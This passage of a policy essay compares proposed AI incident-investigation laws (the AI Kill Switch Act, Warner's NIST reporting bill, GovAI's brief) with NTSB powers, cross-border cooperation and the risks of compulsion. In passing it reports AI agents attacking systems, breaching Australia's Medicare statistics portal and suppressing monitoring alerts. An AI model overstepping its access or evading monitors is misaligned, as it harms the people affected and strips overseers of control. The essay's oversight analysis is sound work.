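Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House two days after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, the bill would require developers to report incidents, preserve forensic records and be able to shut their models down immediately. It would also let the homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence order that an AI system be slowed or shut down if it could cause catastrophic harm. Those orders could stop an ongoing incident, but the preserved records would be more useful to investigators afterwards.

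U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would let companies, researchers and others voluntarily report incidents to NIST. NIST would run a public database that left out the names of affected parties unless they agreed to be named. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and a company would not lose legal privileges or trade secret protection by submitting one.

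Warner's bill would require NIST to link all reports about the same incident under a single identifier, which would be particularly useful for failures across many operators. If Hugging Face had reported a break-in by unknown agents and OpenAI had reported a strange outage on one of its servers, someone at NIST might have connected them. But NIST could not make either company report or hand over its logs. The bill's AI Risk Board would develop tests and good practices, but its listed duties do not include investigating incidents.

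GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, does not draft a law but covers more of what an inquiry would need. Besides better attribution of agents' actions, rules on which data to preserve and legal protection for early reports, it recommends:

- making companies report near misses
- covering incidents during training, testing and internal use
- requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
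- making developers plan their fixes, checking that they carry them out, and sharing the lessons across the industry.

The table compares the NTSB's powers with those in the proposals.

| Power | NTSB | AI proposals that include something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | Yes | Kill Switch Act; GovAI, including near misses |
| Preservation of records | Yes | Kill Switch Act; GovAI |
| Subpoenas and site access | Yes | GovAI wants compulsory independent investigations, which would probably need both |
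| Protection for candid reports | Its own reports are not evidence in damages lawsuits | Warner's bill exempts reports from disclosure; GovAI would pilot legal protection |
| Publication | Full reports | Warner's bill would publish anonymised entries; GovAI wants lessons shared |
| Follow-up | Recommendations, with a deadline for the transport department's reply | GovAI wants checks on fixes |

The Kill Switch Act would secure records and Warner's bill would protect some of what companies disclose, so the two would complement each other fairly well. An inquiry would still need staff with the right to collect and compare those records. GovAI's recommendation of independent investigations comes closest to meeting that need. Its proposal to cover near misses could have mattered a great deal in 2026, because OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, and an outside investigation of any of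 them might have uncovered the message boards.

A duty to report near misses would need a threshold, because a large developer may see agents test the limits of their instructions many times a day. If companies had to report every blocked attempt, officials could easily overlook the few that mattered.

### Incidents that cross borders

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but waited a month to tell the Australian government. It then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. The episode suggests that countries need an agreed contact address as well as legal powers.

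Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out how countries share an aviation accident investigation. The country where the accident happens normally leads. The airline's home country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can each send a representative. The investigation's stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

Under such a system, Australia would lead the inquiry into the Medicare breach, and the United States would send a representative who could help obtain OpenAI's transcripts. Choosing a lead country would be harder if an agent developed in one country ran on servers in another and damaged companies in ten more. Governments could agree that the country with the most serious harm would lead and the others would collect records under their own laws.

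For now, each authority depends on its own leverage over the company. California can subpoena OpenAI because the company is based there, and the EU can make demands of it because it sells its models in Europe. A government with a small market and no AI companies of its own has much less leverage. The 2003 Task Force faced a similar problem in Canada, where it had no legal powers, but the Canadian companies cooperated.

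Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and that the EU is pursuing the issue through the G7, G20 and UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders supports.

Cooperation with China would be harder still. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. If an agent on a Chinese company's servers attacked an American hospital, officials could use such a channel to ask for the agent to be stopped. But a channel alone does not require a company to keep its records or show them to foreign investigators. Each government might also suspect that the other was using an inquiry to study its best models. An agreement to preserve records at once and negotiate access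 later would be less demanding for both sides and would protect the evidence in the meantime.

### The case against compulsion

Companies may disclose less if officials use their disclosures against them. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. In California's lawsuit, for example, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and research OpenAI published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is risky.

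But by the state's account, OpenAI acknowledged most of its incidents only to investigators with legal powers. The best answer is probably to require reports but protect them. The Commission's reporting template takes a small step in this direction by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The NTSB's rule on lawsuits goes further. Protection should not extend to the underlying logs, though, or a company could shield damaging evidence from its victims by putting it in a report.

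Compelling disclosure also risks leaks, because a government that collected transcripts from every serious incident would hold trade secrets, private conversations and working examples of attacks. California's legislature acknowledged this danger when it exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. A secure reading room for transcripts would be safer than a government database.

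Political control is harder to guard against. Officials could use an inquiry to harass a company they dislike, or block one that might embarrass an ally. A power to shut down models, like the one in the Kill Switch Act, would increase the risk, because a company might hesitate to criticise officials who could shut down its main product. A government can also end an inquiry, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows.

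A law could give board members fixed terms, require members from both parties and specify which incidents the board must investigate. The NTSB has fixed terms and limits how many members can come from one party, but President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. Such rules make interference harder and more visible, but they don't rule it out. Inquiries run by companies are also open to interference, because a developer can choose the investigators, narrow the questions and decide when the work is over.
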